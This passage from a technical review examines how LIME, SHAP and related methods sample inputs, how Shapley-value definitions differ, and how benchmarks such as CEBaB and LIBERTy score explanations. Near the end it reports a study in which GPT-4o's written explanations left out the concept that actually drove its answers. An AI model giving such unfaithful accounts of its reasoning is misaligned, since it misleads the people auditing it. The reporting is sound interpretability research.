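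With resampling, a feature's score also depends on how common its value is. Janzing and colleagues discuss a function that adds two features, each either 1 or 2. Suppose feature 1 equals 2 in 90% of records and feature 2 equals 2 in 10%. When both are 2, feature 1 scores 0.1 and feature 2 scores 0.9, although the function treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi had called this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and that the rarer value contributes more to that difference.

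Images have no obvious neutral value. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) mentions filling a removed superpixel with a single colour or a patch from another image, and uses black in its experiments. A black patch removes colour and detail but also adds a dark shape with hard edges. Blurring keeps the average colour, so the coefficient measures only the effect of fine detail. A patch from another photograph may introduce evidence of its own. For time series, *S-LIME* uses zeros, which can be extreme readings rather than missing ones, as with a body temperature of 0°C.

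In text, the measured effect of a word also depends on how the method removes it. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder token may create a kind of input the network never saw in training, and replacing it with a randomly drawn word might produce "very good". A coefficient for "not" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the method used.

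### Inputs that do not occur

Altering features independently can also produce combinations that do not exist. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. To explain the refusal, LIME may query the bank's model about a 24-year-old who has a PhD and works 20 hours a week.

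Burger measured how often independent sampling produces unusual inputs. In a test with two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.95, an altered input counted as unusual if it was less probable than roughly 90% of ordinary data. With noise half as wide as the features' own spread, 38% of independently altered inputs were unusual, compared with 1% when the noise preserved the correlation. In real data on breast tumours, the figures were 66% and 12% for radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both kinds of noise gave about 7%.

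Unusual inputs matter because training constrains a network's outputs only on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, the outputs depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Two networks that give the same outputs for every real customer can give different outputs for 24-year-olds with PhDs, and surrogates fitted to such cases will then explain the two networks differently.

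Some altered inputs are impossible. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records per sampling method and checked them against physical limits (age and capital gains cannot be negative, for example). Independent Gaussian noise broke at least one limit in 72.86% of the records. Noise that preserved the covariance between features did no better, at 73.20%.

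The rate is high because most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time, so with two such features the chance that at least one becomes negative is 75%. Keeping the correlations does not help, because the noise can still make the values negative. Drawing whole records from each person's 150 nearest neighbours in the training data produced no violations.

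These figures do not apply to LIME in general. Burger also ran LIME's own sampler on a different set of six features from the same dataset, of which only age and weekly working hours were numerical. In that test, 0.21% of the altered records broke a physical limit, about 5% fell outside the range of the training data, and nearly all contained fractional values where real records have whole numbers. A violation also does not prove that the surrogate is wrong, since the network may respond sensibly to a slightly negative capital gain. But a fit in which three quarters of the records are impossible is not a reliable basis for conclusions about real people.

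Reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible for someone to make a model's explanations misleading on purpose.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using a conditional average, in which the value of a group of kept features is the model's average output over inputs that share those feature values. For example, if home ownership is kept and the applicant owns a home, the replacements for the other features come from homeowners. KernelSHAP instead draws replacements from the whole dataset, which Lundberg and Lee justified as an approximation that works when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined by sampling from the whole dataset instead of by the conditional average.

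They illustrate this with two binary features that always match and a model that ignores the second. For example, the features could be "owns a home" and "has home insurance", each true for half of all applicants, and the model could output 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. The applicant has both. The table shows the average output under each replacement rule.

| Features kept | Independent replacements | Conditional replacements |
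|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home only | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when insurance alone is kept. With independent replacements, half of the altered applicants own a home, so the average stays at 0.5. Everyone with insurance owns a home, so conditional replacements raise the average to 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the home and 0 for insurance with independent replacements, but 0.25 for each with conditional replacements.

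Changing the insurance input has no effect on the output for any applicant, so the insurance score does not describe any intervention on the model. This can happen even when the two features are not perfectly correlated. If they match for only 90% of applicants, the conditional scores are 0.3 for the home and 0.2 for insurance.

#### The case for breaking the dependence

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on what an intervention does. Setting one of the algorithm's inputs to a chosen value does not change the values of its other inputs, so those should keep the distribution they had before. In symbols, if the intervention sets the features in a set *T* to the values *x*_T, the expected output is

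E[*f*(*x*_T, *X*_rest)],

where *X*_rest follows its ordinary joint distribution and is not conditioned on *x*_T. The features outside *T* stay correlated with one another, and only their link to the features in *T* is broken. For this reason, researchers call the resulting scores interventional Shapley values.

Interventional scores have a serious weakness when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a second model agrees with the first on every real applicant but outputs 5 for someone with insurance and no home. No such person exists, so training would never have corrected this output. The average output with only insurance kept is now 3, which changes the interventional scores to −0.75 for the home and 1.25 for insurance. These scores accurately describe how the model responds to interventions, since removing the home while keeping the insurance raises the output from 1 to 5. But the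 model's output for a nonexistent person has changed the explanation of a real applicant. The conditional scores are still 0.25 each.

#### The case for staying near the data

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start from Lundberg and Lee's definition and treat independent replacement as an error to fix. They want the value of a set of features to be the best guess at the model's output given only those features. On this view, insurance deserves credit because learning that an applicant has it raises the expected output.

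Conditional replacement requires an estimate of which values go together. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate this, such as fitting a Gaussian distribution or giving more weight to training records that resemble the input. In simulations with three Gaussian features and a linear model, all their alternatives beat standard KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, their best method cut the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

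Those errors are distances from the exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations with linear models and measured the distance from each feature's weight times the feature's difference from its mean, which is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. Their preferred method was more accurate by this measure. Each group tested the methods against its own definition, so neither set of results can settle which definition to use.

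The choice can matter a great deal. Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features drawn from customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to their method and lowered it the most according to standard KernelSHAP. They consider their version more trustworthy because of the simulations, but they had no agreed right answer to check it against.

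#### Which question each version answers

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both conditional and interventional Shapley values. Conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, and interventional values depend on inputs unlike the training data. The paper also describes disagreement over whether a feature the model does not use should ever get credit. Some researchers welcome such credit as a way to detect indirect influence. For example, an auditor might want to know how much a model's outputs reveal about applicants' race even if race is not an input. Others regard such credit as a paradox. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) concludes that no replacement distribution is correct in general and that each suits different questions.

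Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about counterfactual faithfulness. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model does not use, and a user who reads that score as the effect of changing the feature will be wrong. Unrealistic inputs are a problem, but they are a reason to ask only about realistic changes, and conditional Shapley values do not measure the effects of those changes either.

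It is possible to stay near the data without crediting unused features. Suppose the altered inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which preserves the correlations, and the surrogate uses the feature values themselves instead of masks. Stein's lemma then gives

Cov(*x*, *f*) = Σ E[∇*f*],

and least squares multiplies this by Σ⁻¹, which leaves the average gradient, E[∇*f*]. A feature that the network ignores has zero gradient everywhere, so its coefficient is zero however closely it tracks another feature.

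Sampling correlated features makes the coefficients less precise, because the fit has few samples in which the features differ. With two features correlated at 0.95, sampling noise in each coefficient has roughly ten times the variance it would have if they were independent. At 0.998, the factor is about 250. The result also requires Gaussian sampling. Without it, for example, an unused feature that is close to the square of a used one can receive weight because it approximates curvature in the network's output.

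### Other ways of sampling

Several variants of LIME generate altered inputs differently. Their developers usually report a better fit or more stable explanations, but a new sampling scheme may also change which effect the coefficients measure.

#### s-LIME

When LIME's bandwidth is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the original input and the regression has almost nothing to fit. Gaudel and colleagues found that every coefficient could then be zero. Their alternative, s-LIME, lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, so a superpixel with an entry of 0.9 becomes a blend of 90% original and 10% black. The method draws entries only from values near 1 and weights all altered inputs equally, so it can stay close to the original and still have enough data to fit. For smooth networks, the coefficients approach the gradient as the range of entries shrinks toward 1.

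On a standard set of small photographs, s-LIME raised the average R² for one image network, AlexNet, from 0.55 to 0.84. For a deep network that classifies time series, it raised the average from 0.10 to 0.73. It brought no gain for another image network on handwritten digits, and little or none for most decision trees and forests, whose outputs are flat almost everywhere. The method cannot handle text, because a word cannot be partly present.

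Fading a patch slightly is also a different intervention from removing it. When a classifier is saturated, a little fading may barely change the output, even if removing the patch would change it a lot. A high R² for s-LIME is therefore good evidence about small changes but weak evidence about removal.

#### GLIME and CALIME

LIME generates many distant inputs and then gives them negligible weight. GLIME avoids this by building the proximity weights into the sampling distribution. Gaudel and colleagues proved that a weighted sample and a suitably chosen unweighted one lead to the same expected regression problem. If GLIME's sampling distribution exactly matches LIME's weighted distribution, GLIME should therefore reduce sampling noise without changing what the coefficients measure.

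Cinquini and Guidotti designed CALIME to generate realistic inputs. It infers a causal graph from a reference dataset, then changes some features that have no causes in the graph and recalculates the features that depend on them. If the graph contains an arrow from age to education, changing a customer's age also changes their education.

CALIME's altered inputs were more realistic than LIME's. On red wine data, the average distance to the nearest real record fell from 0.234 with LIME to 0.092 with CALIME, and R² rose from 0.49 to 0.68. On banknote data, R² barely changed (0.657 to 0.661). Each method's R² was measured on its own altered inputs, so some of the improvement may arise because CALIME's inputs are easier to fit. CALIME's software handles only continuous features and takes about ten times as long as LIME.

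In CALIME's graph, education changes only when age does, so its altered inputs include no direct test of what happens when the education field changes and age doesn't. A user who wants to know that effect would do better with LIME's less realistic inputs, or by making the change and running the model.

#### ABLE

ABLE looks for the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. It takes 150 points near the input, makes a small change to each that flips the predicted class, and then makes another that flips it back. The two points in each resulting pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic surrogate to these 300 points.

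*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with others on six datasets, using three neural networks for each. The table gives averages over all 18 networks. Stability is the overlap between the top five features for an input and those for a slightly altered copy, where 1 means the lists are identical.

| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
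| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| ABLE | 0.906 | 0.915 |

GLIME was slightly more stable than LIME and had the same R², as expected if GLIME only reduces noise. CALIME fitted better but was far less stable. However, Cinquini and Guidotti had used a different measure of stability and found CALIME more stable than LIME when explanations used more than four features.

ABLE's lead in R² is large, but Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and the method's R² fell as they widened it, so it is hard to know how much of the lead comes from a better surrogate and how much from an easier test. LIME did better on one network trained on the Adult data, scoring 0.946 against 0.874 for ABLE's best version.

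When an input is far from the decision boundary, ABLE's coefficients describe which changes matter near the point where the decision would flip. The network may respond quite differently at the input itself. A rejected applicant may care most about the boundary, but someone who wants to know how a small change would affect the current probability needs a fit around the input. ABLE's altered inputs can still be unrealistic. Categories such as a mushroom's colour become numbers before the method adds continuous noise, so an altered mushroom can fall between two colours.

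### The causal graph behind the data

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that disagreements about explainable AI persist because researchers have neglected the causal model behind the system they are explaining. This is a broad version of the argument that an explanation without a causal graph must fail if realistic inputs depend on how features affect one another in the world. The paper sets out six questions about data, models and decisions, and offers a proof that any causal model other than the true one must answer at least one of them wrongly or incompletely.

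This proof establishes less than it seems to, because it assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It also doesn't show which question someone with a wrong model will get wrong. They might be wrong about how income affects savings but still exactly right about how a network uses both.

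One of the six questions is how a model turns inputs into outputs. Karimi argues that data alone cannot answer it, because a hidden variable might affect both input and output, or the output might affect the input. These are obstacles for a researcher who can only observe a system. LIME and KernelSHAP set the inputs themselves and run the network, so no hidden variable affects both the chosen inputs and the output, and the output cannot affect the input. Karimi also separates the causal model of the world from that of the AI model, and describes the study of a network's internals as exact causal discovery on its computation graph.

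The objection is much stronger against claims about the world. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, note that a feature can predict an outcome well without affecting it. They analysed an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th in SHAP importance for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but 2nd among the features that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The two rankings measure different things, so SHAP may still have described the prediction model correctly, but its ranking for that model would be a poor guide to whom the bonus helps.

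Another question is how the model's output would change if something about the person changed, which depends on both the world and the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by letting a change in one feature affect others according to a causal graph. It uses "interventional" only for scores that ignore these links, whereas *Rational Shapley Values* uses the word for scores that include them.

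A causal graph can therefore help a user choose which changes to ask about, but it isn't needed to measure the model's response to them. Even avoiding unrealistic inputs only requires knowing which feature values occur together, not which causes which. In the earlier lending example, someone has to know how much of a raise the applicant would save in order to work out the new bank balance. Running the lender's model on the new salary and balance then gives the new score.

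## Can many local explanations be combined into a general claim about the network?

An auditor of a credit model usually wants to know how it treats applicants in general. A common approach is to explain several hundred predictions and pool the coefficients. The pooled coefficients can support a claim about a feature's average effect over the sampled inputs. They do not show that the feature has that effect on any particular input, and pooling does not correct coefficients that were wrong.

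### Ways of pooling

Suppose a user has explained *n* inputs, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* for input *i*. The mean coefficient, Σ *w*ᵢⱼ/*n*, keeps each coefficient's sign, so positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute coefficient, Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ|/*n*, ignores sign. Bar charts of "feature importance" based on SHAP values usually show the mean absolute value.

LIME comes with a third option, called submodular pick, which selects a few explanations for the user to read. It first gives each feature an overall importance,

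*I*ⱼ = √(Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ|),

with the sum running over all the explained inputs. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of every feature that has a non-zero coefficient in at least one of them. The user decides how many explanations to read, and LIME tries to find the set of that size with the highest coverage. Finding the best set exactly is intractable for large problems, so LIME adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases coverage the most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

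Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on pairs of random forests. They added ten artificial features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The forests in each pair had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user read a few explanations, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more reliably than the other methods. This is good evidence that a few explanations can reveal which features a model relies on, but the simulated user never needed to know the direction of a feature's effect.

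A weakness of the method is that coverage uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a word raises or lowers the output. If a word raises the output in one explanation and lowers it in another, then once LIME has selected one of them, adding the other does not increase coverage.

Pooling local explanations also requires each feature to mean the same thing in every input. This is true of salary but not of superpixels, since the twelfth superpixel of one photograph doesn't correspond to the twelfth of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by properties such as their colours, and left the details to future work.

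#### Noise and frequency

Taking absolute values also makes sampling noise look like importance. Suppose the word "the" has no effect on a spam filter, but its coefficients vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their mean absolute value is about 0.04. If "the" occurs in 1,000 emails, its absolute coefficients add up to 40, while those of a word with a true coefficient of 0.3 that occurs in 50 emails add up to only 15. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that summing noisy local scores favours frequent but irrelevant words. Averaging each word's absolute coefficients over only the emails that contain it would rank the two words correctly here.

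Even without noise, two reasonable summaries can rank features differently. Georgiades and Varnava define one global score that averages each feature's share of the total effect on each individual, and another that divides the feature's total absolute effect by that of all features. Their scores concern effects in the world, but the same arithmetic applies to coefficients. Suppose feature A has a coefficient of 0.09 and feature B has 0.01 on 90 inputs, while A has 0.1 and B has 1.9 on another ten. A's average share is 82% because it matters more on a typical input, but it accounts for only 31% of the total because B's effects are occasionally very large.

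### What the mean coefficient estimates

With Gaussian noise, the coefficient at an input is the network's average slope around it. Averaging over many inputs therefore estimates

E[∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*X* + *ξ*)],

where *X* is a random input from the population and *ξ* is the noise. This is the average slope over the population and its surroundings. With masks, the mean coefficient estimates the average effect of restoring a feature, over both the inputs and the random settings of the other features.

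If the mean coefficient from a Gaussian fit is clearly positive, a slight increase in the feature raises the output on average over this population, provided the noise is narrow enough that each fit mostly reflects the network's behaviour close to the input. The unqualified claim that "the feature raises the output" doesn't follow. Suppose the slope is +10 for a tenth of applicants and −1 for everyone else. The mean is +0.1, but a slight increase lowers the output for 90% of applicants. If the smaller group shrinks to a twentieth of the population, the mean becomes −0.45, although the network has not changed.

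Explaining more inputs makes the estimate of the mean coefficient more precise. If the coefficients have a standard deviation of 1, a random sample of 400 inputs gives the mean a standard error of 0.05. But the individual effects can still differ widely even when the confidence interval for the mean is narrow.

Averaging mask coefficients can misrepresent the effect of a numerical feature. If the output is 3*x* and the baseline is the population mean, the coefficient for an input is 3 times the difference between *x* and that mean. These coefficients average to zero over the population, even though increasing *x* raises the output for everyone. The mean absolute coefficient is positive, but it depends on how widely *x* varies as well as on the slope. This problem does not arise for a word that is either present or deleted.

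### Averages that hide differences and errors

Suppose a network outputs *x*₁ when a second, binary feature is 1 and −*x*₁ when that feature is 0, and each value occurs in half of the population. If the fit holds the second feature fixed, every local explanation is exactly right, with a coefficient of +1 or −1 for *x*₁. The mean coefficient is 0, which would suggest that *x*₁ has no effect. The mean absolute coefficient is 1, which is the right size for every input but gives no direction, and it would also be 1 if the slope were +1 everywhere.

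The mean absolute value can also be wrong for every input. If the slope is 0 for half of the inputs, +2 for a quarter and −2 for a quarter, the mean is again 0 and the mean absolute value is again 1, but no input has a slope of that size. A histogram of the coefficients would show the differences in both examples. Averaging the effects of an ablation over many prompts can hide differences in the same way.

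A histogram does not help when the local explanations are wrong. With uniform masks, AND and OR both get coefficients of 0.5, as shown earlier. Suppose a classifier needs both of two phrases in some texts, like AND, but only one of them in others, like OR. Removing one phrase lowers the output by 1 in the AND-like texts and by 0 in the OR-like ones. But every coefficient is 0.5, so a histogram shows a single spike, which looks like strong evidence of a consistent effect.

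If the two kinds of text are equally common, the pooled coefficient of 0.5 happens to match the average effect. If 90% of the texts are AND-like, removing a phrase lowers the output by 0.9 on average, but the pooled coefficient is still 0.5. Explaining thousands more texts would reduce sampling noise in the coefficients but not this error. The user has to remove the phrases and run the model to find it.

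### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Explanations can range from a separate one for each input to a single one for a whole population. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the choice as a trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, which is the size of the region it has to describe. For a given complexity, a smaller region usually allows higher fidelity, but a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region is of little use.

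For the network with slopes of +1 and −1, if *x*₁ is spread symmetrically around zero, the best single linear surrogate for the whole population is flat and explains none of the variance. A sloping line can fit half of the population exactly. Adding a second line and a rule for choosing between them extends the exact fit to everyone, but makes the explanation more complex.

Widening the region can also reverse a coefficient. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted logistic surrogates within circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive for the widest circle but negative for the smaller ones, where fidelity was higher. When they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a new random sample, one coefficient moved from negative to positive as the circle grew, so a single unusual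 sample does not explain the reversal. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii rather than at one.

Several methods group inputs that share an explanation. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) fits all the local surrogates together and adds a penalty for differences between them. With no penalty, the results are ordinary LIME explanations. As the penalty grows, the surrogates merge into larger groups, until a single one describes the whole dataset. These merges form a tree that the user can read at any level. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) also merges local explanations step by step, and chooses a final collection by weighing its fidelity against the number and size of the explanations in it.

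*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) treats aggregates of local explanations as a third option between local and global surrogates, because a global surrogate can lose details that matter for checking a model. Grouping local explanations works well when they are correct but differ from each other. It cannot separate the AND-like texts from the OR-like ones by their feature coefficients, because those coefficients are identical.

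### Averaging direct interventions

A user who can query the model can also skip the surrogate, make the change of interest to many inputs, and average the resulting changes in output. For 500 inputs with 20 features each, testing one change to each feature separately takes 10,500 model runs, including one for each original input. LIME with 1,000 altered inputs per explanation would take about 500,000 runs and would only approximate the effects.

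#### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows the average output when a feature is set to the same value in every input. For feature *j* and value *v*,

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *x*ᵢ,₋ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other features of input *i*, which keep their original values. The difference between two points on the curve is exactly the average effect, over these *n* inputs, of setting the feature to one value instead of the other. It involves no fit, so curvature and interactions cannot distort it.

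A partial dependence plot can still hide differences between inputs. For the network with slopes of +1 and −1, the curve is flat, but an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each input, would show lines that cross. Partial dependence also pairs every value of the feature with every input, so it can average over applicants who could not exist.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of these unrealistic combinations. The method divides the feature's range into intervals. For each interval, it takes only the inputs whose feature value lies there, moves that value from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the changes in output. It then adds up these averages from left to right to produce a curve.

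Each step therefore stays close to real data, but different inputs supply different parts of the curve. Suppose the output is the product of two features that are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accumulated curve for the first feature rises by 0.5 over that range. But if an input has both features at 0, raising the first to 1 leaves the output unchanged, and if it has both at 1, lowering the first to 0 reduces the output by 1. The rise of 0.5 does not match the effect of a full-range change for either input.

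#### Forward marginal effects

A forward marginal effect is the change in output when one feature of one input increases by a chosen step *h*:

*f*(*x*ⱼ + *h*, *x*₋ⱼ) − *f*(*x*).

This is the single effect of that intervention, with no approximation. The user can average it over a population and report how much it varies.

The effect of one step may be a poor guide to the effects of smaller steps, so the method includes a non-linearity measure. This compares the model's output along the path from *x*ⱼ to *x*ⱼ + *h* with a straight line between the outputs at the two endpoints. Like R², it equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared gap between the output and the line to the variance of the output along the path. A value of 1 means the output changes linearly along the path, and a negative value means the line fits the output worse than a constant would.

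For the function *x*³ − 3*x* at 0, a step of 1 lowers the output by 2, and the measure is 0.80. A step of 2 raises the output by 2, but the measure is −4.2 because the output falls over the first half of the path before rising. The user can see from the negative value that dividing the second effect by two would not reliably predict the first, which neither a coefficient nor an average slope would show.

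#### Splitting the inputs where effects differ

Julia Herbinger and colleagues developed methods that divide the inputs into regions where a feature's effects are similar. One version first shifts the individual curves to a common level, so that only their shapes matter. A decision tree then splits the inputs by their other features, each time using the split that most reduces the differences between curves in the same region.

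For the network with slopes of +1 and −1, one split on the second feature would be enough to produce a general claim that holds for every input. Raising *x*₁ raises the output when the second feature is 1 and lowers it when the second feature is 0. Real models will rarely divide so neatly, and a tree that chooses one split at a time can miss a rule that needs two. For instance, if the direction of a feature's effect depends on whether exactly one of two other binary features is present, splitting on either of those alone may do nothing to separate positive effects from negative ones.

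### CEBaB: effects of edited restaurant reviews

For text, the changes people ask about often involve a concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, that may be spread over many words. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark that measures the effects of such changes directly. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable, making one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while trying to keep everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

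This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each aspect of every text, and another five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

The individual effect of an edit is its counterfactual effect on the model's output, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over all pairs with the same kind of edit. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect went from negative to positive, both in people's ratings and in the predictions of a BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict those ratings.

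| Aspect | Human rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but service and ambiance affect its output too strongly. An explanation of BERT should report the values in the right-hand column, even where people would disagree with them.

#### How the explanation methods scored

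Abraham and colleagues used the individual effects to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how an edit would change BERT's probabilities for each of the five star ratings. They measured errors in three ways: the overall distance between predicted and actual changes, a cosine distance that compares only their direction, and the difference in size alone. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) adds that such scores depend on the choice of both the distance measure and the surrogate, which turns the explanation back into outputs.

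| Method | Overall | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Difference in group means | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The S-Learner is the method most similar to LIME. It fits one logistic regression to BERT's outputs over the whole dataset, using the four aspect labels as features. It had the lowest overall error, but only about a fifth lower than random guessing.

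The "similar real review" method was meant as a simple baseline. It finds another review with the aspect labels that the edited text should have, then subtracts BERT's output on the original review from BERT's output on the one it found. No method did better at estimating the size of an effect, and only INLP did better at estimating its direction. In a two-class version of the task, the baseline's overall error for BERT was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-Learner.

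The difference in group means is a purely pooled estimate: it compares BERT's average output on reviews that describe, say, good food and bad food, and predicts the same effect for every review. Its overall error was 0.82, so such an estimate can predict individual effects poorly. Some of that error may arise because restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, so the comparison mixes the effects of food and service. The true average effect from the edited pairs would not have this problem, but Abraham and colleagues did not test it as a predictor or score how well the methods estimate average effects.

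The comparison is also uneven because only some methods take into account which way the aspect will change. The baseline, the difference in group means and the S-Learner do, but TCAV, which measures slopes along a direction in the network's internal representation, and ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts, do not. CausaLM and INLP try to erase a concept from the representation, so they can only estimate what happens when a review stops mentioning it. Finally, even a very good explanation would not predict every effect exactly, because people can make the same edit in different ways. In 176 cases where two people received the same task, most of the resulting pairs of texts differed by at most one star in their human ratings.

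### Benchmarks since CEBaB

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced human edits with texts written by a language model. The researchers specified how concepts affect one another in three settings: disease diagnosis, job applications and nurses' risk of workplace violence. GPT-4o wrote each text from a list of concept values, a template and a fictional person's background. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated any others that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write a new text from the same template and background.

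The effects therefore differ from CEBaB's. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, because the causal model specified for this artificial world links them. The resulting change in the explained model's output includes the effects of those changes as well as the effect of changing the words that indicate gender.

The table gives averages over five explained models and the three datasets, except for the last method, which was tested on only one dataset. The error combines the three distances from CEBaB. The ordering score measures how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes, with 1 being perfect.

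| Method | Error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

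Like CEBaB's simple baseline, all five matching methods look for an existing text that has the changed concept but otherwise resembles the original. The best one had an error of 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, a small model trained on the task, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o. Earlier work on CEBaB found that counterfactuals written by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, but that their edits do not follow the causal links specified in *LIBERTy*. A method's rank can therefore depend on what counts as the correct counterfactual.

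*LIBERTy* also tests global explanations by comparing each method's ranking of concepts with the concepts' average effects. For GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, the three most important concepts were work experience, education and race. The best of the matching methods listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor relying on it would have missed race. The same method found all three leading concepts for DeBERTa's diagnoses, while ConceptSHAP found only one.

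#### Pooling size but not direction

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) pool effects across questions to test whether language models' written explanations mention the concepts that influence their answers. For each question, another model changed or removed one concept at a time, and the researchers sampled 50 answers to each version. Their statistical model assumes that concepts of the same type, such as those describing a person's identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, but it lets the direction vary from question to question. This makes the estimates of size less noisy without cancelling out a bias that favours different people in different questions.

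The faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it. The table shows averages for 30 questions on each task, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

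The intervals are too wide to rank the models with confidence, and an average can be misleading about a single question. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on a question about which of two volunteers at a bake sale was incompetent. The volunteers' wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but GPT-4o never mentioned wealth in its explanations.

#### General rules for language models

Some researchers have recently looked for general rules instead of average scores. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) add, remove or replace one concept in a prompt at a time and record whether the model's behaviour changes in a chosen way. A language model then summarises the results as a list of strategies that tend to produce that change and strategies that don't. They found that adding irrelevant variables to mathematics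 problems confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 models or o4-mini.

On new prompts, edits chosen using the lists succeeded 1.86 times as often on average as edits chosen without a list. This is better evidence for a general claim than a good fit to the original prompts would be. But the method selects lists for their average success, so a strategy on the list can still fail, or have the opposite effect, on a particular prompt.

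Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to describe how a language model's concepts combine to produce its predictions. The model being explained names the relevant concepts, labels them in each text and writes altered texts. An algorithm then infers a causal graph from the results. In tests on three models, the concepts shown in the graph as direct causes of a variable predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. But there is no known correct graph to compare with, and good prediction doesn't show that the arrows represent causes. The graph also depends on the model's own labels for its concepts, which may not match what drives its answers.

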